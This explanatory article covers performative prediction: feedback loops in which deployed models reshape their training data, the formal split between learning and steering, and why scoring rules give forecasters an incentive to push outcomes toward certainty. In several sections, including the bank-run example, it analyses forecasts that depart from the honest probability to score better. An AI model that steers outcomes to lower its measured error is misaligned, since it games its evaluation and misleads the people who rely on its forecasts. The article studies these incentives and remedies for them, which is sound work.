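# Feedback Loops That Make Data Easier to Predict: How Models and Decision Rules Reduce the Variety of What They Learn From

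## How a deployed model changes the data it is judged on

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's outputs affect the data that people later use to train or test the model or its successor. For example, a video platform trains a model on past viewing to predict how many minutes visitors will spend on each video, then puts the videos with high predictions at the top of the page. Visitors tend to click what they see first, so a video with a high prediction becomes more popular than it would have been further down. This makes the prediction look accurate, and the platform trains its next model on viewing records that the old one helped to produce.

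In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) models expected watch time as the sum of one part that depends on the video's quality and another proportional to the predicted watch time. Suppose a video would get two minutes of watch time from quality alone, and each predicted minute adds half a minute through better placement. If the model predicts two minutes, the video gets three. A model retrained on that data predicts three, and the video gets three and a half. With further retraining, watch time approaches four minutes, twice what the video would get from quality alone.

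The full cycle is to train a model, deploy it, act on its predictions, record the outcomes and retrain. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) traces this cycle for a lender. The lender's model takes an applicant's features, such as a credit score, and outputs a probability of repayment. A rule, usually a simple cut-off, turns the probability into a decision. The borrower later repays or defaults, and the outcome is recorded as the label for that case. The lender adds the features and label to its dataset and retrains the model on all of it. A prediction can also change the world without creating a feedback loop. If a high interest rate pushes a borrower into default, there is a feedback loop only when the default comes back as training or test data.

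Textbook machine learning leaves all this out. It starts from a fixed distribution, meaning a fixed frequency for every combination of features and label, and looks for the model with the smallest average error on it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, a paper that first appeared in 2020, let the distribution depend on the model instead. Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that appears once somebody has deployed that model. The quantity of interest is then

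$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

the average loss $\ell$ over cases $z$ from the new distribution. The theory's name for it is performative risk. Measured risk is a plainer name, since this is the error that the model's owner will actually measure after launch.

### How error can fall when nobody forecasts better

Take a yes/no outcome that happens with probability $p$, and score a forecast $q$ by its squared error. The forecast misses by $1-q$ when the event happens and by $q$ when it does not, so the average error is

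$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The second piece is zero when the forecaster reports the true probability. The first piece, $p(1-p)$, does not depend on the forecast. It is the irreducible uncertainty, the error that remains even for the best possible forecast because the outcome itself varies. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) calls the average of this quantity over a series of events the intrinsic variance.

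Entropy measures the same uncertainty in bits. For a yes/no outcome it is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which gives 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 when only one outcome ever occurs.

| Probability of "yes" | Error of the best forecast | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If something pushes an event's probability from 50% to 90%, the best forecast's expected squared error drops from 0.25 to 0.09. The forecaster has not become more skilled, because they knew the true probability both times. But the error falls only if they update the forecast. Someone who keeps saying 50% still scores 0.25, because that forecast misses by half whether or not the event happens. In a feedback loop, retraining updates the forecast.

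Nobody knows $p$ for real records, but a similar separation works with groups of forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) splits the squared error into two parts in a standard way. One is calibration, the gap between the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies (about 70% of cases given a 70% forecast should occur). The other has the same $p(1-p)$ form as above. Total errors on two datasets can therefore differ because of the forecaster or because of the events, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

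Variety across a whole dataset differs from uncertainty about each case. If half of all borrowers default, the labels carry a full bit of entropy, but a lender who could identify every future defaulter from its data would face no irreducible uncertainty. A feedback loop can reduce uncertainty about each case without reducing variety across the dataset. In one simulation by Pagan and colleagues, recommendations raised the interest of users who already leaned towards an item and lowered everyone else's. This divided the population further while making each person easier to predict.

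### Learning and steering

The parameter $\theta$ appears twice in the formula for measured risk, once in the loss and once in the distribution, so there are two ways to bring the number down. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey that shares its main title with the paper it builds on, separate them. Let $\phi$ be the model in use today and $\theta$ its proposed replacement:

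$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{error on existing data}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\phi))}_{\text{change from moving the data}}$$

The new model's measured risk is its error on the current data plus the change in its error caused by shifting the data. A model can lower this risk by learning, which makes the first term small, or by steering, which makes the second term negative by shifting the data to a distribution on which the model errs less.

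The table's numbers show how much a model's error on existing data can differ from its error after deployment. Today's model predicts a 50% chance of an event that happens half the time, and its error is 0.25. The replacement predicts 90%. Its error on existing data is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, so it would fail any test on stored records. But if deploying it raises the event's probability to 90%, its measured risk is 0.09, and the steering term is −0.32. Half of that 0.32 reduction comes from closing the gap between the forecast and the event's probability, and the other half comes from the outcome becoming more certain. Closing the gap does not by itself guarantee a lower error. If a forecast of 50% lowers an event's probability from 90% to 50%, it closes the same gap, but its error stays at 0.25 because the irreducible part rises by the same amount.

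Hardt and Mendler-Dünner rightly call their formula a tautology, since it adds a term and then subtracts it. The formula doesn't distinguish deliberate steering from accidental steering, so "steering" here covers both. The model's owner can compute the first term from stored data, but can't know the second until someone deploys the new model. The formula does show that a falling error rate is not proof of learning. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) identifies an incentive to steer. Any scoring rule that makes honesty the only best policy for a forecaster who can't influence the outcome also gives higher scores, on average, when outcomes are closer to certain, so a forecaster who can influence the outcome can raise their score by doing so.

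### Four places where variety can disappear

Collapse is a large loss of variety that the loop itself brings about. Where the loss occurs decides what anyone could do about it.

A deployed model can make real outcomes more uniform. In the standard example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank that predicts an elevated risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital model that predicts death. Doctors who act on the prediction may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Better record-keeping cannot show what would have happened with continued treatment, because the treatment was withdrawn.

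A dataset can lose variety even when the population it describes does not. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, and police record crime where they patrol. The lender has no repayment data on rejected applicants who would have repaid, but it could learn about such people by approving some of them. Data also loses variety when people leave. Pagan and colleagues describe speech assistants that work badly for non-native speakers, who then stop using them, so the next model is trained on even fewer non-native speakers. In their simulated recommender, users who got no recommendation left the platform, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who were already there. The less interested of two groups shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89 over 10,000 steps. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) work out how badly this can mislead.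 In their worst case, the predictions turn out right for the people in the sample but wrong for the wider population.

A deployed model can also change the labels, which are often proxies for the outcome. Datasets on reoffending, for example, commonly use arrests as a proxy for crime. If a prediction sends more police after one group, the label "reoffended" can become more common in that group even if its members' behaviour doesn't change. Labels can also shift when annotators see the model's suggested answer and accept it. The cases themselves remain as varied as before, and an independent annotator could relabel them.

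Finally, a model's own outputs can become less varied. This matters most for generative models, whose text or images may end up in the training data of later models. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat that as a variant of ordinary retraining in which the model's output serves as the data. In the extreme, a single-label outcome, nearly all recorded cases or nearly all of a model's answers have the same label.

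Pagan and colleagues classify loops another way, by what a decision changes: who appears, what they are like, which features the system reads, what the outcome is, or which cases enter the training set. They checked these five types against 24 papers, many of them on fairness. None of the types implies a loss of variety. In their simulation, new observations from the feature loop gradually corrected a measurement error that had understated one group's interest.

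### Self-defeating forecasts and welcome reductions

Some feedback loops make a model's predictions worse. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes drivers leaving a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road, and a navigation system predicts that a small cross-country road will be faster. So many drivers take the advice that the small road jams, which makes the prediction wrong. The second term in the split above is positive here because deployment moved the data to where the model does worse. The data has not collapsed, since travel times are at least as varied as before.

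Other loops do reduce variety, as intended, because people built the systems to prevent the outcomes they predict. A collision alarm that works leaves a record of near misses and almost no collisions, so nearly every case has the same label. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that flags patients likely to return soon after discharge, so that staff can follow up and prevent the readmission. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite American school districts that predict which students may fail to graduate and spend extra resources on them.

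These cases also show that variety and measured error can move in opposite directions. Suppose the hospital model correctly gives a patient a 60% chance of readmission, and follow-up care cuts the chance to 10%. Irreducible uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but the forecast's measured error rises from 0.24 to 0.34 because the model still predicts 60%. Retraining then brings the error down, but the retrained model rates such patients as safe when they are safe only because the staff intervene. So neither a drop in variety nor a drop in error establishes the other, and neither shows whether the change was bad.

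### From Morgenstern to performative prediction

In a 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast with enough authority changes what people do and so invalidates itself. In one of his illustrations, Sherlock Holmes chooses a railway stop while Moriarty tries to guess it. Every guess gives Holmes a reason to get off elsewhere, which gives Moriarty a reason to guess again. Morgenstern concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not make forecasting possible.

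Two 1954 papers, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices and one by Herbert Simon on elections, showed that a forecast can come true even when publishing it changes the outcome. If the outcome is a continuous function of the published forecast, $y = R(\hat{y})$, with both between 0 and 1, then at least one forecast satisfies $\hat{y} = R(\hat{y})$ and comes true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a pencil line drawn inside a square from the left edge to the right. The line represents $R$, and it must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, unless the pencil is lifted. For example, suppose a candidate's vote share is 70% minus a quarter of whatever share the pollster announces, because some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe. Announcing 60% would produce 55%, but announcing 56% would produce 56%.

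The proof needs that continuity, but real responses often have thresholds. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised Covid example in which the government imposes distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many infections exceeds one half, and distancing always keeps infections low. Any forecast above one half then leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many, so no single probability is right, although a pair of conditional forecasts (many infections without distancing, few with it) is. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) had already found that, in a model of a market economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg's *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) still maintained that most self-defeating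 predictions of social events have at least one correct version.

These earlier writers all asked whether a public forecast could be true. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues took the question to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each case from its features and its owner keeps retraining it. They distinguished a stable model, which would not change if retrained on the data it produces, from the model with the lowest measured risk, and showed that the two can be different. Perdomo returned to the older question in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). He proved that an efficient procedure can always find well-calibrated forecasts, with or without thresholds, if the forecaster may randomise. He also constructed a yes/no case in which a well-calibrated forecast stays near 50% and has an error of about 0.25, the worst available. In the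 same case, a constant forecast of 0 or of 1 makes the outcome almost certain and has an error of 0.01.

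## Lowering error by making outcomes more certain

Someone forecasting rain can lower their squared error only by bringing the forecast closer to the true probability. A forecaster whose announcements influence the event can also lower it by making the event more certain, sometimes even when this leaves the forecast further from the true probability. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, work out when accepting that wider gap reduces the total error.

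Let $p(q)$ be the event's probability after the public has heard the forecast $q$. The average squared error splits as before, except that both parts now depend on the forecast:

$$\mathrm{error}(q) = (q-p(q))^2 + p(q)\,(1-p(q)).$$

The last term, the variance of the outcome, shrinks as $p(q)$ approaches 0 or 1. A slightly wrong forecast that makes the outcome more certain can therefore have a lower expected error than an exactly right one.

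To put numbers on this we need a rule for how the public responds. Tsoy and colleagues use a straight line. When people move towards the forecast, the rule is

$$p(q) = a\,q + (1-a)\,\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the natural rate, meaning how often the event would happen if nobody responded, and $a$ is the strength of the response. With $a=0.3$, the rate moves 30% of the way from its natural level to the forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses the same rule for self-fulfilling forecasts such as those of inflation, where people who expect higher prices buy early and so push prices up.

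### Why the honest forecast is not the best one

Suppose the natural rate is 60%. A forecast of 60% leaves the rate unchanged, so the forecast is accurate and has an error of 0.24. If $a=0.3$, raising the forecast by one point to 61% raises the rate to 60.3%. The 0.7-point gap between forecast and rate adds about 0.00005 to the error, but the outcome's variance falls by about 0.0006, twelve times as much. The error added by a gap grows with the square of the gap, so a small gap adds very little, while the fall in variance is roughly proportional to the change in the forecast.

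The forecaster should keep nudging until the two balance. Setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best forecast,

$$q^* = \pi + \frac{a\,(\pi-\tfrac12)}{1-2a},$$

provided that $a$ is below one half and the answer lies between 0 and 1. With $a=0.3$ it is 67.5%. The rate becomes 62.25% and the error is about 0.238, a saving of just under one per cent. The table gives the best forecast for several strengths of response, always with a natural rate of 60%.

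| Strength $a$ | Best forecast | Resulting rate | Squared gap | Outcome variance | Total error | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.25% | 0.003 | 0.235 | 0.238 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 0.026 | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.63 |

In the last row, the forecaster announces that the outcome is certain and is wrong 16% of the time. This forecast is badly calibrated, but its error is a third lower than the honest forecast's because the outcome has become much more predictable, with its entropy falling from 0.97 to 0.63 bits.

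Other scores share this problem with squared error. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster without influence does best only by being honest. Chan proves that under the straight-line response, no strictly proper score makes the honest forecast the best one unless the natural rate is exactly 50%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the straight-line assumption. It shows that if the response is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth curves, then, short of complete certainty, there is zero probability that the best-scoring forecast matches the event's resulting probability. It also proves that the gap between the two is at most a constant times the strength of the public's response. In its simulations with squared error, gaps of more than 5 to 10% were common.

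### The jump at one half

The table skips from an 80% forecast to a 100% one, and something does change in between. Substituting the response into the error gives

$$(1-2a)\,q^2 - \big(2(1-a)\pi - a\big)\,q + (1-a)\,\pi.$$

When $a$ is below one half, the graph of the error against the forecast is U-shaped, so the best forecast can lie between 0% and 100%. At one half the graph is a straight line. Above one half it is an upside-down U, so the best forecast is always 0% or 100%. With a natural rate of 60%, the best forecast reaches 100% a little earlier, at about $a=0.44$, because the bottom of the U then moves past 100%, outside the range of possible forecasts.

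The change is most abrupt when the natural rate is close to 50%. If it is 51%, the best forecast is 55.5% at $a=0.45$ but 100% at $a=0.5$, where the rate jumps to 75.5%. With a natural rate of 49%, the best forecast at $a=0.5$ would be 0%, and the rate would drop to 24.5%. A two-point difference in the natural rate therefore determines whether the forecaster pushes the rate up or down, and the outcome becomes much more certain either way.

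All this assumes that the public reacts to a forecast before it is scored. Tsoy and colleagues also consider forecasts that come out faster than people can respond, so that each one affects only the next round. With a single round, the forecaster gains nothing from steering and reports the truth. The same is true in the last of two rounds, but in the first the forecaster has an incentive to steer. Suppose $a=0.3$, the natural and current rates are both 60%, past rates have no lingering effect, and the second round's error is weighted by 0.9. The best first forecast is then 62.9%, which adds 0.0009 to the first round's error but raises the second round's rate to 60.9% and lowers that round's error by 0.0018.

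### When the public reacts against the forecast

Drivers who hear that a road is clear tend to fill it. Tsoy and colleagues represent such reactions with a negative $a$ and measure the response from the midpoint of 50%. If the natural rate is 60% and $a=-0.3$, the resulting rate is 72% minus 0.3 times the forecast.

When people react against forecasts, announcing 60% lowers the rate to 54% and gives an error of 0.252, which is worse than announcing 50% every time. The forecast that comes true is 55.4%, with an error of 0.2471. The best forecast is 54.4%, which leads to a rate of 55.7% and an error of 0.2469. As before, the forecaster gains by making the outcome more certain, here by understating the event's probability so that the public reacts less. The outcome is still less certain than it would have been without any forecast. To keep the rate at 60%, the forecaster would have to announce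 40%, which has an error of 0.28, so no forecast both comes true and leaves the rate unchanged.

Forecasts don't jump to the extremes in this setting, because $1-2a$ is positive for any negative $a$. They do so only when forecasts come out faster than people react and the reaction is strong. A forecaster who plans ahead then alternates between extreme forecasts, and traffic swings from one road to the other. Each round is easier to predict, although the record over many rounds contains plenty of both outcomes.

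### A calibrated forecast with the worst score

In the examples so far, honesty is not the forecaster's best policy, but it isn't the worst either. It is the worst in the case Perdomo built, mentioned earlier. There, the event's probability is one percentage point higher than any forecast up to 50% and one point lower than any forecast above 50%. So a forecast of 30% produces a probability of 31%, and a forecast of 80% produces 79%.

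No single forecast exactly matches the event's frequency, because the frequency jumps from above the forecast to below it as the forecast passes 50%. But the forecaster can randomise, announcing 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The event happens 51% of the time after the first announcement and 49.1% after the second, so the average forecast and the average frequency are both 50.05%. As the two announcements move closer together, the remaining miscalibration disappears under any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

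The error of this calibrated forecast is 0.25, the same as for calling a fair coin. Compare it with the alternatives:

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Squared gap | Outcome variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 0.0001 | 0.2499 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 31% | 0.0001 | 0.2139 | 0.214 |
| 10% | 11% | 0.0001 | 0.0979 | 0.098 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |

The scale is symmetric, so a forecast of 100% also has an error of 0.01. Every fixed forecast differs from the true rate by exactly one percentage point. This gap adds 0.0001 to every score, so all the differences in score come from the outcome's variance. At either extreme, 99 cases in 100 have the same label, and entropy has fallen from 1 bit to 0.08.

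The best-calibrated forecast scores worst because calibration compares a forecast only with the frequency that followed it. That comparison is enough when forecasts have no influence, since the frequency would have been the same whatever the forecaster announced. Here every other announcement would have led to a different frequency, which calibration ignores. A constant forecast of 0 is also only one point away from being calibrated, so a calibration check would barely separate the two forecasters, even though their errors differ by a factor of 25. Yet neither forecaster can tell one case from another, and neither knows anything about the event that the other doesn't.

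The result also doesn't depend on using squared error. Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of exactly 0 for something that happens 1% of the time has an infinite expected penalty, so the forecaster would announce about 0.15% instead, and the event would still almost stop happening.

### Stable models and models with the lowest measured risk

Perdomo's 50% forecast shows how far a stable model, $\theta_S$, can be from the model with the lowest measured risk, $\theta_O$. The stable model only has to beat its rivals on the data that it produced itself:

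$$\theta_S \in \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_S)), \qquad \theta_O \in \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta)).$$

Perdomo proves that calibration leads to stability. If yes/no forecasts stay calibrated when checked against every rival model in a collection, no rival in that collection has a lower squared error on the data those forecasts produced. This doesn't guarantee that a rival would still do no better on the data it would produce if it were used instead. After the 50% forecast has been in use, the records contain about as many yeses as noes. On those records, "always forecast 0" has an error of 0.5, twice that of the 50% forecast, but its error would be 0.01 after launch.

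Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the owner can confirm that a model is stable from that model's own data, by checking that retraining would not change it. But to confirm that a model has the lowest measured risk, the owner must know how the data would respond to every other model, which usually also makes such a model much harder to find.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable model can be worse than the best model by any amount. It proves that the only stable model can have the highest measured risk of all, even when the loss function is well behaved. The paper's example is abstract, but the straight-line response has the same shape if we set the natural rate to 50% and $a$ to 0.6. Ordinary retraining would then settle at the stable forecast of 50%. But the error of a forecast $q$ is $0.25-0.2(q-0.5)^2$, which is highest at exactly 50% and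 falls to 0.20 at 0% or 100%. The jump at one half is also a special case of the paper's results. The paper derives a general threshold for the strength of the response, below which measured risk keeps its bowl shape under certain conditions. For a yes/no event with a straight-line response and squared error, that threshold is $a=0.5$.

Two more of their examples show that the effect isn't limited to yes/no events. In one, the outcome is a positive number whose average always equals the forecast and whose spread grows in proportion to it. Every model is stable here because every forecast comes true on average, so the data can never contradict it. The model with the lowest measured risk forecasts zero for everyone, which makes every outcome zero and leaves no variation and no error.

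In the other example, the average outcome stays fixed and only the spread depends on the forecast. Suppose the average is 10 and the standard deviation is half the forecast. An accurate forecast of 10 has a squared error of 25, all of it from the spread. A forecast of 8 misses the average by 2, which adds 4 to the error, but it also lowers the variance to 16, so the total is 20. The forecaster gives up accuracy about the average to make individual outcomes less scattered.

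### What the argument needs

The incentive is general but often tiny. In the straight-line model, the best forecast lowers the error by $a^2(\pi-\frac12)^2/(1-2a)$ compared with an honest one, as long as the best forecast stays short of 0% or 100%. With a natural rate of 60% and $a=0.1$, that is a reduction of about 0.0001 on an error of 0.24. Tsoy and colleagues defend their straight line as an approximation to any response when the response is weak. This is reasonable, but the dramatic results come from strong responses, where the defence no longer applies. A real public might follow a forecast of 70% but dismiss one of 100%. The evidence is theorems, calculations and simulations, and none of these papers measures how strongly people respond to a forecaster in actual use.

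The forecaster must also know how people will respond, because a mistake can make the error larger than an honest forecast would. Suppose the natural rate is 60% and a forecaster announces 100%, believing that $a$ is 0.6. If nobody responds, the event happens 60% of the time and the error is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for an honest forecast. If $a is actually 0.3, the error is 0.28, which is still worse. At this natural rate, announcing 100% beats the honest forecast only when $a$ is above 0.4.

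A forecaster can learn the response by experiment. In one simulation by Tsoy and colleagues, an algorithm made extreme forecasts at random for four rounds, estimated the response from the results, and quickly settled on the forecasts that the theory predicts. The simulated public followed the straight-line rule, which made the estimation much easier than it would be with real people. Miller and colleagues tried a similar approach on a simulated lender. They deployed randomly chosen models, estimated how the data moved, and used that estimate to choose the best model. A few thousand observations were enough, whereas a method that adjusted the model by trial and error had not fully converged after a million. The lender's predictions became more accurate, but repayment did not become more certain, because the simulated borrowers changed only their features, such as their financial records, and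 not whether they defaulted. So the experiment shows that anticipating a response can lower error, but it does not test for collapse. Whether ordinary training finds such strategies without being set up to look for them is a separate question.

Finally, the argument requires a score that is the same whichever outcome becomes certain. Squared error meets this requirement because its expected value for an accurate forecast, $p(1-p)$, is the same at 10% and 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system forecasts the chance of a bank run, and whose readers rely partly on the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. On the response curve they chose, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% each match the chance of a run that they produce, with expected errors of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. Even a forecaster restricted to these accurate forecasts would therefore get a lower error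 from 10% or 90% than from 60%, and would have no reason to choose 10% over 90%, although a run is far less likely at 10%. Without that restriction, the forecaster would get its lowest error, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%.

Steering can also benefit people unintentionally. Tsoy and colleagues imagine a company that estimates how often its drug works, and they assume that patients who believe in a drug do better on it. If the drug would cure more than half of patients even without this effect, the forecast with the lowest error exaggerates the cure rate and also raises it. More patients are cured, but the exaggeration makes it harder to tell which drug on the market is best.

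### Changing the objective

One response is to punish dishonesty. Chan adds an audit with a penalty that grows as the forecast moves away from the natural rate. In the example with a natural rate of 60% and $a=0.3$, a penalty equal to the squared distance from the natural rate lowers the best forecast from 67.5% to 62.1%. Heavier penalties bring it closer to 60%, but it never reaches 60% while the forecaster is also paid by a strictly proper score. With fixed pay and an audit, the best forecast is honest. But the auditor needs to know the natural rate, which the forecaster was hired to find out, and Chan concedes that it is unclear how anyone would impose such a penalty on an algorithm. Oesterheld and colleagues instead design scores for yes/no events that bring the best forecast as close to honest as one likes, provided the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They prove that this is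 impossible for events with three or more outcomes.

Conditional forecasts, like the pair in the Covid example, avoid the problem by giving the probability of an outcome for a particular reaction to the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* explains that if a forecast affects the outcome only through people's reaction, that conditional probability doesn't depend on the forecast.

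Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, also use conditional forecasts, but theirs are conditional on a decision by the model's user, who states which outcome is wanted. They object that squared error rewards accuracy even when the outcomes are bad. If $y=1$ means that a student graduates, a school could instead minimise $1-y$, a loss that contains no forecast and falls only when more students graduate.

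Their small example can be restated in terms of students. There are two equally common types of student and two kinds of help, and each kind suits one type and harms the other. A student graduates with probability 80% after the right help and 20% after the wrong help. If the school gives everyone the right help, forecasting the true probability of 80% has an expected squared error of 0.16. The error is also 0.16 if the school gives everyone the wrong help and the forecast is 20%. The loss $1-y$, which is 1 if a student doesn't graduate and 0 otherwise, averages 0.2 under the first policy and 0.8 under the second.

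Kim and Perdomo train one model to serve users with different objectives. For each person, the model outputs the probability of the outcome under each available decision, and the user then picks the decision that is best under their own loss function. The model only has to estimate correctly the average loss of each decision rule in a chosen collection and of the rules that result from its own predictions. It doesn't have to reproduce the true probabilities, which may be very complicated. Kim and Perdomo prove that a reasonably small model can do this for any collection of bounded losses, as long as the losses and the rules are simple to compute.

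The method needs data from randomised decisions, so somebody has to assign help to students at random and record what happens, which is often expensive and sometimes unethical. Even with this data, a model that is too simple can fail. In the example with two types of student, neither the student's type nor the kind of help predicts graduation on its own, so a plain logistic regression predicts a 50% chance of graduating for everyone and gives no basis for recommending one kind of help over another. The method also covers only effects on outcomes. It assumes that decisions don't change who the students are or which features they arrive with, so it doesn't account for people who leave the system or adjust their records to suit it.

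Putting the desired outcome into the objective doesn't preserve variety either. If a school minimises $1-y$ perfectly, every student in its records graduates. Everybody wanted that outcome, but the records still contain only one label. Changing the objective determines which label remains. An owner who wants to keep a mix of outcomes, perhaps to go on learning from them, has to specify that separately.

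Miller and colleagues suggest adding a penalty when the data move away from a target. Retraining alone ignores this penalty, because on any fixed dataset it is the same for every model, so the stable models don't change. The penalty helps only an owner who anticipates how the data will respond to the model. The proposed penalty is the squared distance between each case and the target, for example to control a lender's average default rate. But a single loan either defaults or doesn't, so with a target of 10% and a true default rate of $p$, the average penalty is $0.01+0.8p$, which is lowest when nobody defaults. Like the squared error of a forecast, it includes the variance of the outcome, so it tends to be lower when outcomes are more certain. The penalty would have to apply to the default rate itself to hold that rate at 10%.

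## What repeated retraining does without any intent to steer

Most owners of deployed models don't work out in advance how people will respond to a prediction. They wait for new data and train the model again. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of this routine repeated risk minimization. Each new model is the one with the smallest average error on the data that the last one produced:

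$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \mathrm{Risk}(\theta,\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)).$$

The data stay fixed while the owner searches for the next model, so a candidate's ability to move the data doesn't improve its score, and there is no incentive to exaggerate. In the previous section's example, the natural rate is 60% and the public moves 60% of the way towards any forecast. A forecaster trying to minimise measured risk would announce 100%. If the first forecast is 90% and the owner simply retrains, the event happens 78% of the time, so the next forecast is 78%, followed by 70.8%, 66.5% and so on down to 60%. The variance of the outcome rises from 0.17 to 0.24. Retraining here undoes the first model's influence and leaves the data harder to predict, but with some other responses it strengthens that influence and leaves the data easier to predict.

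### When retraining settles on one model

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model, whatever the first model was, if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how far the data distribution moves when the model's parameters change by one unit. The theorem uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape the old distribution into the new one, as if both were piles of earth.

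The other two quantities describe the loss. It must be bowl-shaped, with curvature of at least $\gamma$ everywhere, so that it has one lowest point and a slight tilt moves that point only slightly. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the bowl's slope can change when a data point changes by one unit.

The proof combines these limits. If two models differ by one unit, their data differ by at most $\varepsilon$, so the slopes of the two bowls differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta$, and their lowest points by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. When this ratio is below one, each retraining brings any two starting models closer together. With a ratio of one half, ten rounds shrink the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that retraining reaches the stable model exactly only after infinitely many rounds, so in practice the owner stops when the updates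 become small enough.

We can't infer from a model's convergence how varied the data will end up, and retraining can easily fail to converge. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, retraining can jump between the two ends of the parameter range forever, however weakly the data respond to the model. In another of their examples, the outcome is always 0 if the forecast is at least one half and always 1 if it is lower. Retraining then produces the forecasts 1, 0, 1, 0 without end, and the error is as large as possible even though each batch of data carries only one label.

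They also simulated a lender using real credit records of 18,357 people, who could adjust three of their ten features to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when people responded weakly and oscillated when they responded strongly. A variant that took only one small training step per round also settled under weak responses, although none of the settings met the condition proved to guarantee this. The condition was therefore stricter than necessary, at least in this simulation. Like the simulation by Miller and colleagues, this one does not test for collapse, because only the applicants' features changed.

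Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the requirement that a model's influence on its data be weak and smooth "patently false in practice". Doctors often treat patients whose predicted risk exceeds a cut-off, so a tiny change in the prediction can trigger treatment and abruptly change the probability of the outcome. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that even when influence is smooth, if it is just past the 2020 limit, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which computer scientists expect no efficient method.

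Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the owner draw a model at random from a fixed mixture. They show that there is always a mixture that no single model beats on the data the mixture produces, and that an owner can find one with fairly few deployments. In the example with the jump, an even mixture of a 50% forecast and one just below it is very nearly stable. Both labels are then equally common, and the error is about 0.25, compared with 1 under plain retraining.

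### A lasting signal under strong feedback

Hardt treats strong influence differently. In his watch-time model, the average outcome is $c f^* + b f_t$, where $f_t$ is the current prediction, $f^*$ is a signal that the model can't affect (here the video's quality), and $b$ and $c$ are the strengths of the two influences. The owner minimises squared error plus a penalty of $d$ times the squared prediction. Such penalties, known as regularization, usually stop a model from fitting noise, but here the penalty limits the feedback.

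If the average outcome is $m$, the prediction that minimises $(f-m)^2+df^2$ is $m/(1+d)$. Each retraining therefore gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{c\,f^* + b\,f_t}{1+d}.$$

Unless it starts at the fixed point, this sequence converges only if $b$ lies between $-(1+d)$ and $1+d$, and its limit is $c f^*/(1+d-b)$. The table shows a case with a signal of 1 and $c=0.2$, starting from a prediction of 0.

| Retrainings | $b=0.5$, $d=0$ | $b=1.2$, $d=0$ | $b=1.2$, $d=1$ |
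|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
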